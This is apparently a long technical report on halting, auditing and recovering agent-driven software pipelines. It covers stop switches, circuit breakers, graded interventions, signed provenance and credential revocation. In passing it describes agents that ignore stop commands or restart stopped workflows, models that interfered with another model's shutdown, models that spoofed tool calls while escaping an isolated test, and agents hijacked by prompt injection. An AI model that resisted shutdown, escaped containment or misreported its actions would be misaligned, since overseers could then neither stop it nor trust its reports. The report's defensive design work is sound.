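| Staged writes | The job that carries out agents' requests | Agents keep reading, working and spending | Maintainers; a breaker on rejected requests | Before the next write | Requests that go out of date while they wait |
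| Merge queue | All merges, including people's unless the project exempts them | New pull requests; releases of merged code | Repository administrators; a breaker on failed tests | Before the next merge | A set of linked changes, only some of them merged |
| Release and deployment | New versions reaching users | Merges; copies already installed | Release managers; a breaker on failed trial deployments | Before the next upload | A package without its release notes; an update on some servers only |
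| Credentials | Every action that needs the revoked token | Local work; actions with other tokens | Account administrators at GitHub or the registry | Seconds, or when the token expires if the service doesn't recheck it | Any series of requests, including a clean-up |

Controls near the top of the table leave little work unfinished, but they don't stop a bad change already in the queue. Stopping releases protects users even before anyone knows which agent is at fault, and a pause of a few hours usually does little harm. If the maintainers suspect the fixing agent, they should therefore freeze releases first, then stop the job that performs its writes, and then end its process. If they end only the process, its earlier pull requests will keep moving towards release.

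The fourth column can cause trouble because the person who notices the problem may be able to pause the merge queue but not change the firewall or revoke a registry token. For each position, the project needs at least two people who have the necessary rights and know how to use them.

A stop can also be too broad. MuleSoft, which sells a stop switch for agents, says that on most platforms an operator can stop an agent that is looping through tool calls only by tearing down the whole runtime, which takes several minutes and takes healthy agents offline. MuleSoft's product can instead stop one request, one session, one agent or all of a customer's agents. It blocks the agent at every model proxy at once, so the agent can't continue through another proxy, and other agents refuse its requests. However, a test suite or upload that has already started could continue because it doesn't need the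 model.

A complete stop therefore usually combines controls at several positions. Kelly, in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, points out that ending an agent's loop leaves its credentials, tools and child agents in place. Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026), in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, require every agent to have a documented kill switch that halts the agent, revokes its access and preserves its state for investigators. A maintainer who deletes the fixing agent's container would halt the agent but make it impossible to preserve its state.

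### Asking an agent to stop, and making it stop

Jiang and Lysenko's setup prompt for new software factories includes a stop switch that every agent must check before each write. Agents in their design start at most once an hour, do one limited task and keep no memory beyond the shared board. A shared switch suits this design because one setting can reach every agent, including those that haven't started yet. A person must also give approval before the setup session turns on the schedules.

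The switch works only if each agent reads it and obeys. The instruction to do so is text in a prompt, so it has the same weakness as an instruction to ignore hostile issues. An agent could skip the check because of a bug, a prompt injection, or losing the instruction during a long session. A maintainer might also throw the switch after an agent has read it but before the agent writes. And a check before writes doesn't stop an agent from reading private files or spending money.

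The security vendor miniOrange describes an agent that was deleting a user's emails. The user typed "Stop" and "Cancel the task", but the agent kept deleting until someone ended its process through the operating system. The user's messages had gone into the same stream of text as the agent's other input. Ending the process worked because it didn't depend on how the model interpreted that input.

An enforced stop puts the check in a program that the agent can't alter. In the date library, the job that carries out staged writes could read the switch immediately before each request to GitHub, and refuse the request if the switch was off or unreadable. If an agent ignored the switch, its requests would then never reach GitHub. Microsoft (2026) applies the same principle in *Applying security fundamentals to AI*, which advises companies never to rely on AI for access decisions and to leave them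 to deterministic mechanisms. The drawback of refusing requests when the switch is unreadable is that a fault in the switch stops the factory.

It still makes sense to tell agents about the switch. An agent told to stop can save its work and leave a note, which an agent cut off at the proxy can't do. The maintainers could announce the stop, give the agents a minute to finish, and then enforce it.

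#### Who may change the switch

An agent that can edit the switch can undo a stop, even while pursuing a legitimate goal. Suppose the maintainers disable the fixing agent's workflow, and a maintenance agent has a standing goal to repair broken automation. The maintenance agent may mistake the disabled workflow for a fault and turn it back on. The design by Jiang and Lysenko includes a manager agent that adjusts the other agents' schedules, so it needs a clear rule that the manager must not change a schedule a person has stopped.

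An agent also has a task to finish, and a stop prevents it from finishing. Fortune (2026) reports on research in which all seven models tested interfered with the shutdown of another model. Maintainers don't have to estimate how likely their own agents are to interfere with a shutdown if the agents' access tokens don't grant permission to change the halt switch.

The switch should therefore be outside the repository that the agents edit, for example in organisation settings that only named people can change. The list of those people and the limits that trip the circuit breakers should have the same protection. Agents can safely request a stop, or even start a narrow one, as long as only a person can lift it.

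#### Microsoft's requirements

Microsoft addresses shutdown in both its guidance for building AI systems and its rules for models. Its Secure Development Lifecycle (SDL) is a set of practices for building software securely. *Microsoft SDL* (Microsoft, 2026), a February post about extending those practices to AI, lists shutdown mechanisms that ensure "safe termination under adverse conditions" as one of six new topics. Microsoft promises practical guidance later, but the post doesn't specify what must stop, how fast or on whose authority. Petri's *Microsoft Introduces AI Containment Strategies for Secure Enterprise Adoption* reports that the company's advice on containing agents also calls for rapid shutdown mechanisms.

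Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the company's own models never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model should fail a task if it can't complete it without breaking a rule. A fixing agent that followed this rule would report an unfinished fix instead of working around a stop.

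ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reported that Microsoft was not yet training models on its draft code and that a revised version would guide development from 2027. The draft therefore doesn't yet show how models behave when someone stops them. Training makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Microsoft seems to accept this, since WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the code will also inform its technical controls and monitoring.

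### Circuit breakers

Someone has to notice a problem before they can use a stop switch. OWASP warns that a compromise can spread through connected agents faster than people can reason about it, as SC Media reports. A circuit breaker can act when nobody is watching, but only on something a program can measure. Aurelius and Vitruvius recommend setting limits on cost, running time, calls to outside services and error rate, and placing them in the infrastructure, outside the agent. When an agent exceeds a limit, the system that runs it pauses the work and alerts an operator.

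The simplest breaker counts actions over time. If it counts pull requests across all runs, it can catch excess activity that GitHub's per-run limits miss. If the date library normally gets four agent pull requests a day, the breaker might stop new runs at twelve. This would catch a loop or a flood of issues, but a single harmful pull request would not trip it.

A spending breaker works best at the model proxy, because every model request passes through it. Aurelius and Vitruvius note that an agent caught in a loop can make thousands of calls in minutes. They suggest investigating any agent that uses three times its expected number of tokens, the units of text by which model companies charge. They also say agents that reason at length can use 10 to 100 times more tokens than expected. If so, automatically stopping agents at that threshold would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and it makes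 sense to investigate first.

Repeated refusals may indicate that an agent is trying one forbidden route after another, but agents that behave correctly get refusals too. At the 3% false refusal rate that Hegelich and colleagues couldn't rule out, a session with 300 tool calls would produce about nine, so a breaker that trips after five refusals would stop most long sessions. Counting each type of refusal separately works better. One attempt to use the publishing key could stop the fixing agent immediately, while a refused web address might count only after many repeats.

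Failed checks are a good reason to stop merging, especially if the tests fail on the main code, because every later change builds on it. A breaker triggered by failed checks can catch only the problems those checks detect. The 25 wrong fixes at Socket passed all their checks, so they would not have tripped it. An agent that loosened a check would also make the breaker less sensitive.

#### False stops and late stops

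Raising a limit makes it less likely to stop healthy work but lets a real problem run longer. On a sampled day with 69 merges, Socket's agents cost about $1,200. At the same cost per merge, the busiest day, with 115 merges, would have cost about $2,000. A limit of $1,800, one and a half times the sampled day's spending, would have stopped the factory on its busiest day. A limit of $2,400 would have let work continue that day, but it would also have let a runaway agent waste more money.

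The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the harm that an immediate stop would prevent and F the cost of a false stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × F

If the harm would be ten times as bad as a false stop, stopping is justified whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A release job can do far more harm than that, so its breaker should trip on weak evidence. The breaker for a triage agent that might mislabel a few issues can require stronger evidence.

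Anything that makes a false stop less disruptive also justifies stopping earlier. MuleSoft uses this argument for its restore function, which it says returns an agent to its exact earlier state, so that a false alarm delays work by seconds. MuleSoft is promoting its own product and gives no measurements. Restoring the agent also doesn't restore its environment. If the fixing agent stops for six hours, other changes may have merged in the meantime, and it will resume with outdated information about the code.

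NHIMG argues that switching off an agent that other work depends on can cause a new incident, because context is lost and tasks are left unfinished. It recommends containing the agent in stages, narrowing its access while work continues. The date library's pipeline could block new runs and releases after a first alarm, and end running agents only after a second alarm or a maintainer's decision.

### How many changes get through

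Changes keep merging between the moment an agent goes wrong and the moment a stop takes effect. If r is the merge rate, d the time needed to detect the problem and s the time needed to stop merges after that, the number of changes that get through is

exposure = r × (d + s)

At Socket's peak of 115 merges a day, a total delay of two hours gives

(115 ÷ 24) × 2 ≈ 9.6

or about ten changes. At the factory's more usual rate of about 35 a day, it would be three. These are the changes that someone has to examine again, and many of them may be fine.

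Detecting a problem often takes longer than stopping the pipeline. At Socket, 22 of the 25 known wrong fixes came to light within a day of merging. If detection took a full day and stopping took five minutes, about 115 changes would get through at the peak rate, and an instant switch would have kept out less than one of them. A faster switch matters most for problems that people or circuit breakers notice at once. Even then, an average rate can hide bursts. The agent at Bashi AI merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds, so a stop that took one minute would have been too late to block any of them.

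A hold between merging and release gives detection more time before a change reaches users. If every change waits for a time h, the number released before the stop is

released = r × (d + s − h), or zero if h is longer than d + s

The table below is an illustration that assumes a steady 115 merges a day and a stop that blocks both releases and merges.

| Time to detect and stop | Merged before the stop | Released with no hold | Released with a 4-hour hold | Released with a 24-hour hold |
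|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 38 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| 26 hours | 125 | 125 | 105 | 10 |

The hold between merge and release doesn't reduce the number of changes in the main code, so the maintainers still have to find and fix the bad ones. It also fails if the stop closes only the merge queue, because changes that had already merged would still be released when their wait ended.

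Of the seven wrong fixes that Socket is known to have released uncorrected, three went out after someone had reported them. A rule that blocks a release while such reports are open could have stopped those three, but not the other four, which nobody had reported in time.

### Graded interventions in the Five-Plane architecture

Most of the controls described so far either let an agent continue or stop it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a wider range of responses. A policy engine, which the paper calls the reasoning plane, makes each decision using fixed rules. The other four planes carry out those decisions through a company's existing controls on networks, identities, machines and data.

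The engine can intervene at seven points in an agent's work: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves material, selects a tool, fills in the tool's arguments, carries out the action, receives the result, and when the system seals the record of what happened. It has six possible interventions:

| Intervention | What happens | Example in the date library |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until a condition is true | The release agent waits while the engine rechecks its permissions |
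| Escalate | A person or another higher authority decides | A maintainer decides whether to publish version 4.2.1 |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | The fixing agent reads a test password and loses network access |
| Modify | The engine rewrites the action before it takes effect | The engine removes an unapproved package from an install command |
| Defer | The action waits for another event, up to a deadline | The upload waits for a security scan to finish |
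| Rollback | The agent returns to an earlier checkpoint, and the system reverses what it did since | The system closes the agent's pull request and deletes its branch |

One of Tallam's examples is a coding agent with access to a repository, a secrets manager and a deployment pipeline. The agent can read code and run tests without interruption. The deployment tool always requires escalation at the moment of action, and a sub-agent that writes tests doesn't inherit the right to use it. The engine also stops the agent from reading a secret and then opening an external pull request in the same session, although each step is allowed by itself.

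Approval depends on what an action can do, not on the name of the tool. In the date library, pushing a version tag might start the release job. An agent would then need the same approval to push the tag as to call the release tool, provided the maintainers had recorded that both can publish a package. If they forgot to record this for the tag, the engine would not require approval to push it.

Some controls must act before an action, and if one of them fails or is unavailable, the action doesn't go ahead. Projects can let less important controls act afterwards, in which case a failure may trigger a rollback. A pause can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes, even if the maintainer who paused it is away. A pause used as an emergency stop should therefore have no time limit. Deferring an action is safer than a timed pause because the engine makes a new decision at the deadline.

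#### What a rollback can undo

To roll back, the system needs a checkpoint from before the action and a reverse action for every step since then. For example, it can close a pull request the agent opened or restore a label the agent removed. For deployments, Tallam would use the pipeline's own rollback machinery, which can return a website's servers to the previous version.

Some effects cannot be undone. The system cannot unsend an email, and withdrawing a package from the registry does not remove it from computers that have already installed it. Tallam therefore sorts actions by whether the system can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. Under this rule, publishing the date library should need approval beforehand, however good the rollback system is.

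Rollback also gets harder when several agents work at once. If the fixing agent changes a function and another agent builds on the new version, reversing the first change breaks the second. Tallam suggests detecting such conflicts but doesn't work out a method. The checkpoints take time and storage, and both grow with the amount of material the agent is working with.

#### How much Tallam tested

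Tallam built the policy engine and measured it on simulated agents. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so speed is not a concern. In a replay of one attack, the engine correctly narrowed an agent's permissions after it had read confidential material. But Tallam also simulated the four planes that carry out decisions, so the tests don't show whether a real agent would stop or a real deployment would roll back.

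The design also depends on the software that runs the agent. Tallam says that all such software lets an outside program intervene when the agent carries out an action, but little of it allows this when the agent forms a plan. A project might therefore have only the action point out of the seven, where it can hold a deployment for approval but is too late to rewrite the plan behind it. Because each intervention acts on one agent's run, the date library would still need separate switches for its merge queue and release job.

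### When a stop goes wrong

Turning off a trigger doesn't end jobs that have already started, and ending them abruptly can leave the project in an inconsistent state. Suppose the release job uploads version 4.2.1 and then stops before it records which commit it used. Users can install the package, but the project's own records don't list it. The job should define points where it can stop safely, and a maintainer should be able to choose between letting it reach the next one and ending it at once, which is better if the upload itself is malicious.

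Scheduled agents can restart work that someone has stopped. An agent with no memory of earlier runs has no record of the stop, so something outside it must block the new run. Recovery tools are a particular risk because they may not distinguish a run that a maintainer halted from one that crashed. Socket's second factory has an agent that restarts blocked runs, and one of its sweeps resumed 11 of 22. The pipeline needs a separate "stopped" status that only a person can clear, and every scheduler, retry rule and recovery agent has to obey it.

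Sub-agents may outlive the agent that started them, especially if they run on other machines with their own tokens. The token chain proposed by Hegelich and colleagues could help stop them. The security kernel checks every token in the chain against a root key, so changing the key would disable the fixing agent's token and every weaker copy, even if nobody knew how many sub-agents there were. Using a separate key for each task would avoid stopping healthy agents. Changing the key would not disable passwords for outside services that the sub-agents had obtained another way.

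If maintainers pause the merge queue because an agent has introduced a security flaw, they also block the fix, which has to go through the same queue. The project therefore needs a route that stays open during a stop, for instance one that lets two maintainers merge and release a specific commit after the usual tests. No agent should be able to use this route or decide that a change is urgent enough for it.

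Outsiders may try to trigger a stop. If twelve pull requests in a day shut down the fixing agent, and any issue can lead to a pull request, anyone with an account can shut it down by filing twelve issues. An attacker who knows about an unfixed flaw would have a good reason to do this. The maintainers can limit the damage by counting activity from strangers separately and letting it stop only the triage agent. Even an attacker with many accounts could then only delay the sorting of issues.

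A stop inside the checks needs different treatment because an interrupted review can look like a clean one. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, warns that text in a document under review can end a model's run before its checks execute, and recommends recording the result as incomplete. In the date library, a review agent that stopped early would leave no complaints on the pull request, so the pipeline should merge only after an explicit pass.

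### The missing tests

There is very little evidence on whether halting controls work in running pipelines. Jiang and Lysenko haven't evaluated the prompt that contains their stop switch. Operators stopped the agents in Socket's second factory on day 16, but the study doesn't report how long this took or what work was left unfinished. The *2026 CISO AI Risk Report*, a survey that Kelly cites, found that only 5% of security leaders were confident they could contain a compromised agent. The survey measured confidence, so the share who could actually contain one could be higher or lower.

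Three measurements would be especially useful: the time from a stop to the last write, the number of jobs and sub-agents that keep running after the stop, and the rate of false stops over several months of normal work. A project could use the measured time to replace the guess for s in the exposure formula. The rate of false stops would show whether operators are likely to raise the limits or switch the breakers off.

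A project can collect some of this evidence itself. MuleSoft advises its customers to rehearse stopping and restoring an agent outside production. The date library's maintainers could go further in a copy of their repository. They would start all the agents, operate each control in turn, and wait long enough to see whether any schedule restarts the work. They would then try to release an urgent fix while everything else was stopped. Finally, they would repeat the exercise with an agent instructed to ignore the switch, since an enforced stop should work just as well without the agent's cooperation.

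## Provenance, logs and recovery after a stop

After stopping the agents, the maintainers have to work out what went wrong and who received the results. If version 4.2.1 of the date library turns out to be harmful, they need to know which code went into it, which agent wrote that code and what else the agent changed. They can find out only if the pipeline kept reliable records before the stop.

### How a provenance attestation works

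A provenance attestation is a signed record of which system built a piece of software, from what and how. For version 4.2.1, the build system would make one like this:

1. It fetches the commit that the maintainers approved for release.
2. It runs the build and computes a hash of the finished package.
3. It writes a statement containing the hash, its own identity, the repository and commit, and any settings that came from outside the build.
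4. It signs the statement with a key that the build steps can't reach, and publishes the statement alongside the package.

An attestation has no effect until someone checks it, as SLSA's *Build* points out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users. Before a registry accepts the package or a server deploys it, a checking program should confirm that:

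- a builder on its list of trusted builders signed the statement;
- the hash in the statement matches the package;
- the repository, the type of build and the outside settings are the ones it expects for this package.

The program should refuse the package if a check fails, the attestation is missing, or the statement contains a setting the program doesn't recognise.

Maintainers can register the expected values with the registry, or the checking program can compare each release with the previous one and report differences. An attacker who can change the registered values can get a false package accepted, so SLSA suggests requiring two people for any change to them. A check at the registry protects every user, but only a check on the user's side still works if someone takes over the registry.

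### SLSA and the 2022 factory design

SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, the current one, in November 2025. It rates builds and source code separately. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | The build system records how it built the package | Catches mistakes, such as building the wrong commit, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Exposes changes made after the build |
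| 3 | The service also keeps runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

Level 3 addresses the kind of shared cache that exposed Cline's release job. It gives no protection if someone takes over the build service itself.

SLSA version 1.2 adds a track for source code. According to SLSA's *Source*, level 1 requires version control, level 2 a preserved history with attestations of who changed what, and level 3 continuous enforcement of the project's own rules. Level 4 requires two trusted people, both human, to agree to every change to a protected branch. Two maintainers must therefore review any change the fixing agent submits, unless the project counts the person who requested the change as its author.

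SLSA lets a project exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule, such as Dependabot or a bot that moves code between repositories. Its definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. The exemption is much safer for scripts than for coding agents, because prompt injection changes what an agent does without changing its code. An agent could meet the definition and still follow instructions that a stranger wrote in an issue.

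The Secure Software Factory, which the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published in 2022, shows which parts of a pipeline produce and check such records. Attestors confirm the identity of the machines and the programs running on them. A pipeline observer records which tasks ran and in what order. An admission controller checks build requests, the packages that a build fetches and the finished software against fixed policies. When a build runs user-supplied code, a network jail stops that code from fetching anything else.

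This structure also works for a pipeline with agents, but the design focuses on the build and assumes that the repository already has suitable review and testing. Its recommended tools date from early 2022, so a team adopting it now should compare each one with current alternatives.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid attestation for version 4.2.1 would show that a known build system made this package from this commit, but not that the month-end fix is correct or that anyone wanted it. SLSA explicitly doesn't address code quality or producers who deliberately publish malicious software, and its rating of a package doesn't cover that package's dependencies.

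An automated check would have given different results for the attacks on Cline and Trivy. The unauthorised Cline release came from outside Cline's pipeline, so it could not have carried a valid attestation from that pipeline. Users could have rejected the release for lacking one if Cline had already been attesting its releases, but Cline started only after the attack. The Hacker News quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who advises users to watch for packages that suddenly lose their attestations, and maintainers to turn off publishing by token.

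Aqua Security found that the attackers used a compromised service account to start Trivy's own release automation, which published the malicious version. An attestation from that automation could well have been valid. To catch the attack, a verifier would have needed evidence about the source, such as proof that two maintainers had approved the commit.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes that a pipeline should accept only certain facts from each source of evidence. For a piece of evidence e, the accepted facts are

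accepted(e) = claimed(e) ∩ allowed(source of e)

A build system can establish which commit it built. If its attestation also includes a field reading "approved by a maintainer", the pipeline shouldn't rely on that field, because the approval happened elsewhere. Koch's strict version rejects the whole attestation. The accepted facts from all the evidence must cover everything the release requires, and a single failed result blocks the release. Koch has tested the scheme only on prepared scenarios in reference code, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs in a working pipeline.

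### Recording which agent made a change

Build provenance starts from a commit and doesn't record how an agent produced it. GitHub has partly closed this gap for its own agent. Each of the agent's commit messages now links to the session logs (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). The agent also signs its commits, which appear as "Verified". According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the mark means the agent made the commit and nobody has tampered with it. A commit the agent wrote under prompt injection would get the same mark.

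An author's name on an unsigned commit is much weaker evidence than a signature. The Trivy attackers copied the original authors, dates and messages onto their malicious commits, but could not copy GitHub's signatures. GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions, possibly because the attackers had locked them after making their changes.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording who wrote each line of code. It links each range of lines to a conversation and a model, and labels the author as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It doesn't define where projects should store the records or how to keep them accurate when developers merge or reorder commits.

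Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a more complete record. They work at JFrog, which sells software registries, so the company would benefit if projects adopted the idea. Their design would handle the month-end fix as follows:

1. A program attached to the harness records each agent session, including the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results.
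2. It uploads the logs to a registry that the agent can't alter.
3. When the fix becomes a commit in the main code, the program signs a statement about that commit. The statement names the harness and an accountable owner, and contains a hash of each log. It can also list the model, the tools, the instructions and the human reviewers.
4. Before the merge or release goes further, a gate checks the signature, the commit and the hashes. It then applies the project's rules, such as a list of approved models.

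A language model can also review the logs to assess what fixed rules can't, such as whether the agent kept to its task. Its assessment goes into a separate signed statement and doesn't change the first one.

The date library's maintainers would have to make the model, instructions and reviewer fields required, because the format leaves them optional. The reviewer field also holds only a login or an email address, so at Bashi AI, where agent sessions approved changes through Manji's account, it would have listed Manji as the reviewer even for those changes.

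As Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, a signature doesn't show that the program captured every session. If the fix came from two sessions and one ran outside the approved harness, the statement would omit that session and still look complete. A gate can at least refuse a commit that has no statement. On GitHub, the check must report a failure when the statement is missing, because a skipped check still satisfies the requirement. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report any use of them in a real pipeline.

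### Logs at each boundary

Records made by the harness cover what the agent asked for. To learn what it actually reached, the maintainers also need logs from the programs around it. GitHub keeps logs at four places in Agentic Workflows:

| Place | What GitHub records | What the maintainers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Network activity and destinations | Whether the fixing agent's container contacted an unknown server |
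| Model proxy | Details of requests to the model and its responses | When the container used the model, and how often |
| Tool gateway and connected tools | Tool calls | Which issues and files the agent requested |
| Agent's container | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables | Whether a program looked for secrets |

Investigators need more than one log to reconstruct the order of events. For example, the firewall log might show an upload to an approved site, while the tool-call log shows that the agent had just read a private file.

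The agent must not be able to change these records, because a faulty or hijacked agent may also misreport its work. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test. The investigation found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A log kept by a separate gateway would show which calls reached the tools.

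The first three logs come from programs outside the agent's container, while the fourth is probably the easiest for an attacker to tamper with. The pipeline should copy all four to outside storage during the run, since GitHub's hosted runners are temporary. A signature exposes edits to a record but doesn't prevent its deletion, so the storage must also block agents and pipeline jobs from deleting records.

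A complete log may contain passwords that the fixing agent read during a tool call, so access to the logs also needs to be limited. Kainan and Hershman note that a project may later have to delete a log for privacy reasons. If it does, the signed statement still preserves the main facts.

The logs are also too long to read from start to finish. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) reports on 45 real coding-agent sessions with 102,233 records and 20,577 tool executions, or about 457 executions per session. The date library's maintainers would need an index searchable by commit, package and tool.

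### Preserving records and revoking access

Suppose version 4.2.1 has been public for six hours when a user reports that it sends files to an unknown server. The maintainers stop the release job, the staged writes and the agents. They trace the problem to a malicious helper package that the fixing agent added. The package also ran on the test runner, where it could read several secrets.

One maintainer should copy the logs, the attestation and the harmful package to protected storage while another revokes credentials. Deleting the package or the agent's container before copying the evidence would lose it, and waiting for a complete copy before revoking credentials would leave the stolen keys working.

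Revoking a credential disables it, while rotating it also creates a replacement. Creating replacements before revoking every old credential is risky because an attacker with one valid token could steal the new secrets. This may be how attackers kept their access after Aqua Security's incomplete rotation in March. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the public advisory on the attack, reports that Aqua Security didn't revoke every credential at the same time and that the process took a few days.

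To avoid this, every old credential has to stop working before the first new one exists. If rᵢ is the time when old credential i stops working and nⱼ is the time when someone creates new credential j, the rule is

max(rᵢ) < min(nⱼ)

The pipeline can't publish anything between those two times. This has little effect on the date library because its releases have already stopped. A company whose customers depend on the same credentials would have to accept an outage, so it may be tempted to replace them one at a time.

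The maintainers also have to confirm that each old credential no longer works. Cline overlooked its exposed npm token because it relied on npm's management page, which didn't list that token. Rizwan reports that Cline now tests the credential itself and compares fingerprints. The date library's maintainers should likewise try the old publishing key and check that the registry rejects it.

### Tracing every affected change and release

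The attestation for version 4.2.1 identifies the commit, and the agent's session records show when the helper package entered the project. The maintainers can then search for every session, pull request and build that used the same package.

The search should go back to when the weakness appeared, which may be long before the bad release. Cline audited everything it had published from 21 December, when it added the triage agent, to 17 February. It matched each version of its editor extensions to a repository tag and an authorised workflow run, and compared every file in its npm packages with the source code. The file comparison is stronger evidence, because the weakness could have let an attacker interfere with an authorised run.

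Different components may also have been exposed for different lengths of time. The malicious Trivy program was available for about three hours and 20 minutes, but the ready-made pipeline step was exposed for almost 12 hours. Checking only the shorter period would have missed more than eight hours of possible runs.

### What can and cannot be undone

| Effect of the bad release | Can the maintainers undo it? | What they should do |
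|---|---|---|
| The project's website runs version 4.2.1 | Yes | Deploy the last version that the audit cleared |
| The main code contains the harmful change | Usually | Add a commit that reverses it, and retest later changes that depend on it |
| The registry offers version 4.2.1 | Yes, for new downloads | Withdraw it or mark it unsafe, and publish a clean 4.2.2 |
| Users have installed version 4.2.1 | No | Tell them how to find it and remove everything it added |
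| An attacker has copied secrets | No | Make the secrets useless and look for signs that someone used them |
| An attacker has copied private files | No | Identify the people affected and tell them |

A corrected release doesn't necessarily remove what a bad one installed. Cline users had to uninstall OpenClaw separately after updating. On developers' machines, the malicious Trivy program could install another program that kept running, so replacing Trivy wasn't enough.

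SLSA warns that erasing the harmful commit from the repository's history changes the identifiers of all the commits built on it, which may break projects that refer to them. Copies of the erased code can also survive in backups and on developers' machines. Maintainers can instead reverse the change with a new commit, which leaves the existing identifiers intact and keeps the evidence.

After revoking the old credentials, the maintainers can create new ones on a machine that the helper package never reached. They should replace every secret that the affected runners could read, even without proof of theft, as OSV advises users of the altered Trivy to do. Aqua Security's list of secrets to replace includes cloud keys, registry tokens, database passwords and the private keys that websites use for encryption. Other projects whose pipelines installed version 4.2.1 must also replace their secrets.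 If the attacker took a signing key, every program that verifies attestations must stop trusting that key, or it will still accept forged ones.

### Retesting and restarting in steps

The maintainers have to retest the pipeline as well as the code. They should clear the caches, build version 4.2.2 on a new runner and compare the package with its source. They should also have the fixing agent request an unapproved package in a copy of the repository, to confirm that the pipeline now blocks it.

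The agents can then return in stages:

1. People review and release version 4.2.2 while all the agents remain off.
2. The triage agent starts again, but can only suggest labels.
3. The fixing agent works on a few chosen issues. It starts without the notes and branches from the affected period, which the maintainers have archived.
4. The merge queue accepts agents' changes again, with a longer hold before release.
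5. Schedules and normal limits resume.

A maintainer should read the logs from each stage before allowing the next one. A quiet period alone is poor evidence that the attacker has lost access. At Cline, eight days passed between the failed revocation and the unauthorised release. At Trivy, 18 days passed between the incomplete rotation and the main attack, and the attackers returned three days after Aqua Security contained it. Restarting everything after one quiet week would have been wrong for both projects. Maintainers can test the old credentials and learn the same day whether they still work, but only for the credentials they remembered to list.

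## The published reference designs compared

The maintainers of the date library could choose each control separately, but they would then have to make sure the controls work together. If they start from a published design, part of that work is already done. They could consider GitHub's Agentic Workflows, ActiveSecHarness, the Five-Plane architecture and the Secure Software Factory from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), as well as designs from GitLab, Amazon Web Services (AWS), an independent researcher, OpenAI and a group of six government agencies.

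### From the first request to the release

GitLab's Security Standard divides the protection of a software factory into five stages. GitLab's *Secure software factory* sets out what a team should be able to show, which might look like this in the date library:

| Stage | What the team should be able to show | In the date library |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | Every person, service and agent has a known identity, an owner and only the access its task needs | The fixing agent has its own account, and a named maintainer answers for it |
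| Isolate | Builds and agents run with limits on files, credentials, tools and network access | The tests run in a container without the publishing key |
| Verify | The required checks don't depend on whoever made the change | The fixing agent can't alter the old tests that judge its fix |
| Release | The software that ships is the software that passed the checks | The registry receives the package built from the approved commit |
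| Respond | The team can stop activity, revoke access, trace affected changes and confirm repairs | The maintainers can stop the fixing agent, cancel its token and find its other changes |

GitLab's *What is a software factory?* bases all five stages on policy, audit records and ownership. It also states that neither a task description nor an agent's plan should grant extra permissions. The permission rule P = U ∩ A ∩ T has the same effect, because the task's scope, T, can only remove actions. GitLab cautions that the standard is its own framework and does not replace a team's own risk assessment.

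AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* starts from seven risks, with prompt injection first, and groups its controls by when they act. Some work in the programmer's editor while the agent writes code, and others work in the pipeline afterwards. AWS also labels each control as deterministic, model-based or human. These labels help readers identify the controls that persuasive text might defeat.

For the month-end bug, a maintainer would first approve a short specification that says what must change and what must keep working, such as subtracting weeks. This guards against scope creep, in which an agent told to fix one bug also rewrites nearby code or turns off an unreliable test. A steering document gives the agent standing security rules at the start of each session, and scanners in the editor check each file when the agent saves it. The pipeline then runs its own scans, starting with the search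 for secrets because it uses the fewest resources. A second model, preferably different from the one that wrote the change, compares the change with the specification before a person reviews it.

Several of the controls in the editor are files in the repository where the agent works. In Kiro, AWS's coding tool, the steering documents, automatic checks and settings for connected tools are all stored in one project folder. An agent able to edit this folder could change the rules for later sessions, so AWS relies on version control and review to expose such edits. AWS also recommends a separate, limited credential for each connected tool, but supplies it through the agent's configuration, where the agent may be able to read it.

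### Agents that operate and repair software

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs in containers across a cluster of servers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that look after these clusters by reading logs, restarting programs and changing settings.

The design assumes that an attacker already controls every choice the agent makes. The agent therefore has no direct connection to the cluster's control interface and must send each request to a gateway. The gateway checks the agent, the user, the tool and the tool's arguments. The arguments matter because the same tool can raise the number of copies of the website from three to four, which is routine maintenance, or set it to zero, which takes the site offline. If the gateway accepts a request, a tool server that holds the necessary credential carries it out, and the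 cluster checks the request against its own rules.

In production, the agent can read data and open pull requests without approval. It needs a person's approval to change anything directly, and it can't delete anything. Each approval expires and covers only one exact request, so the agent can't reuse it for a different action.

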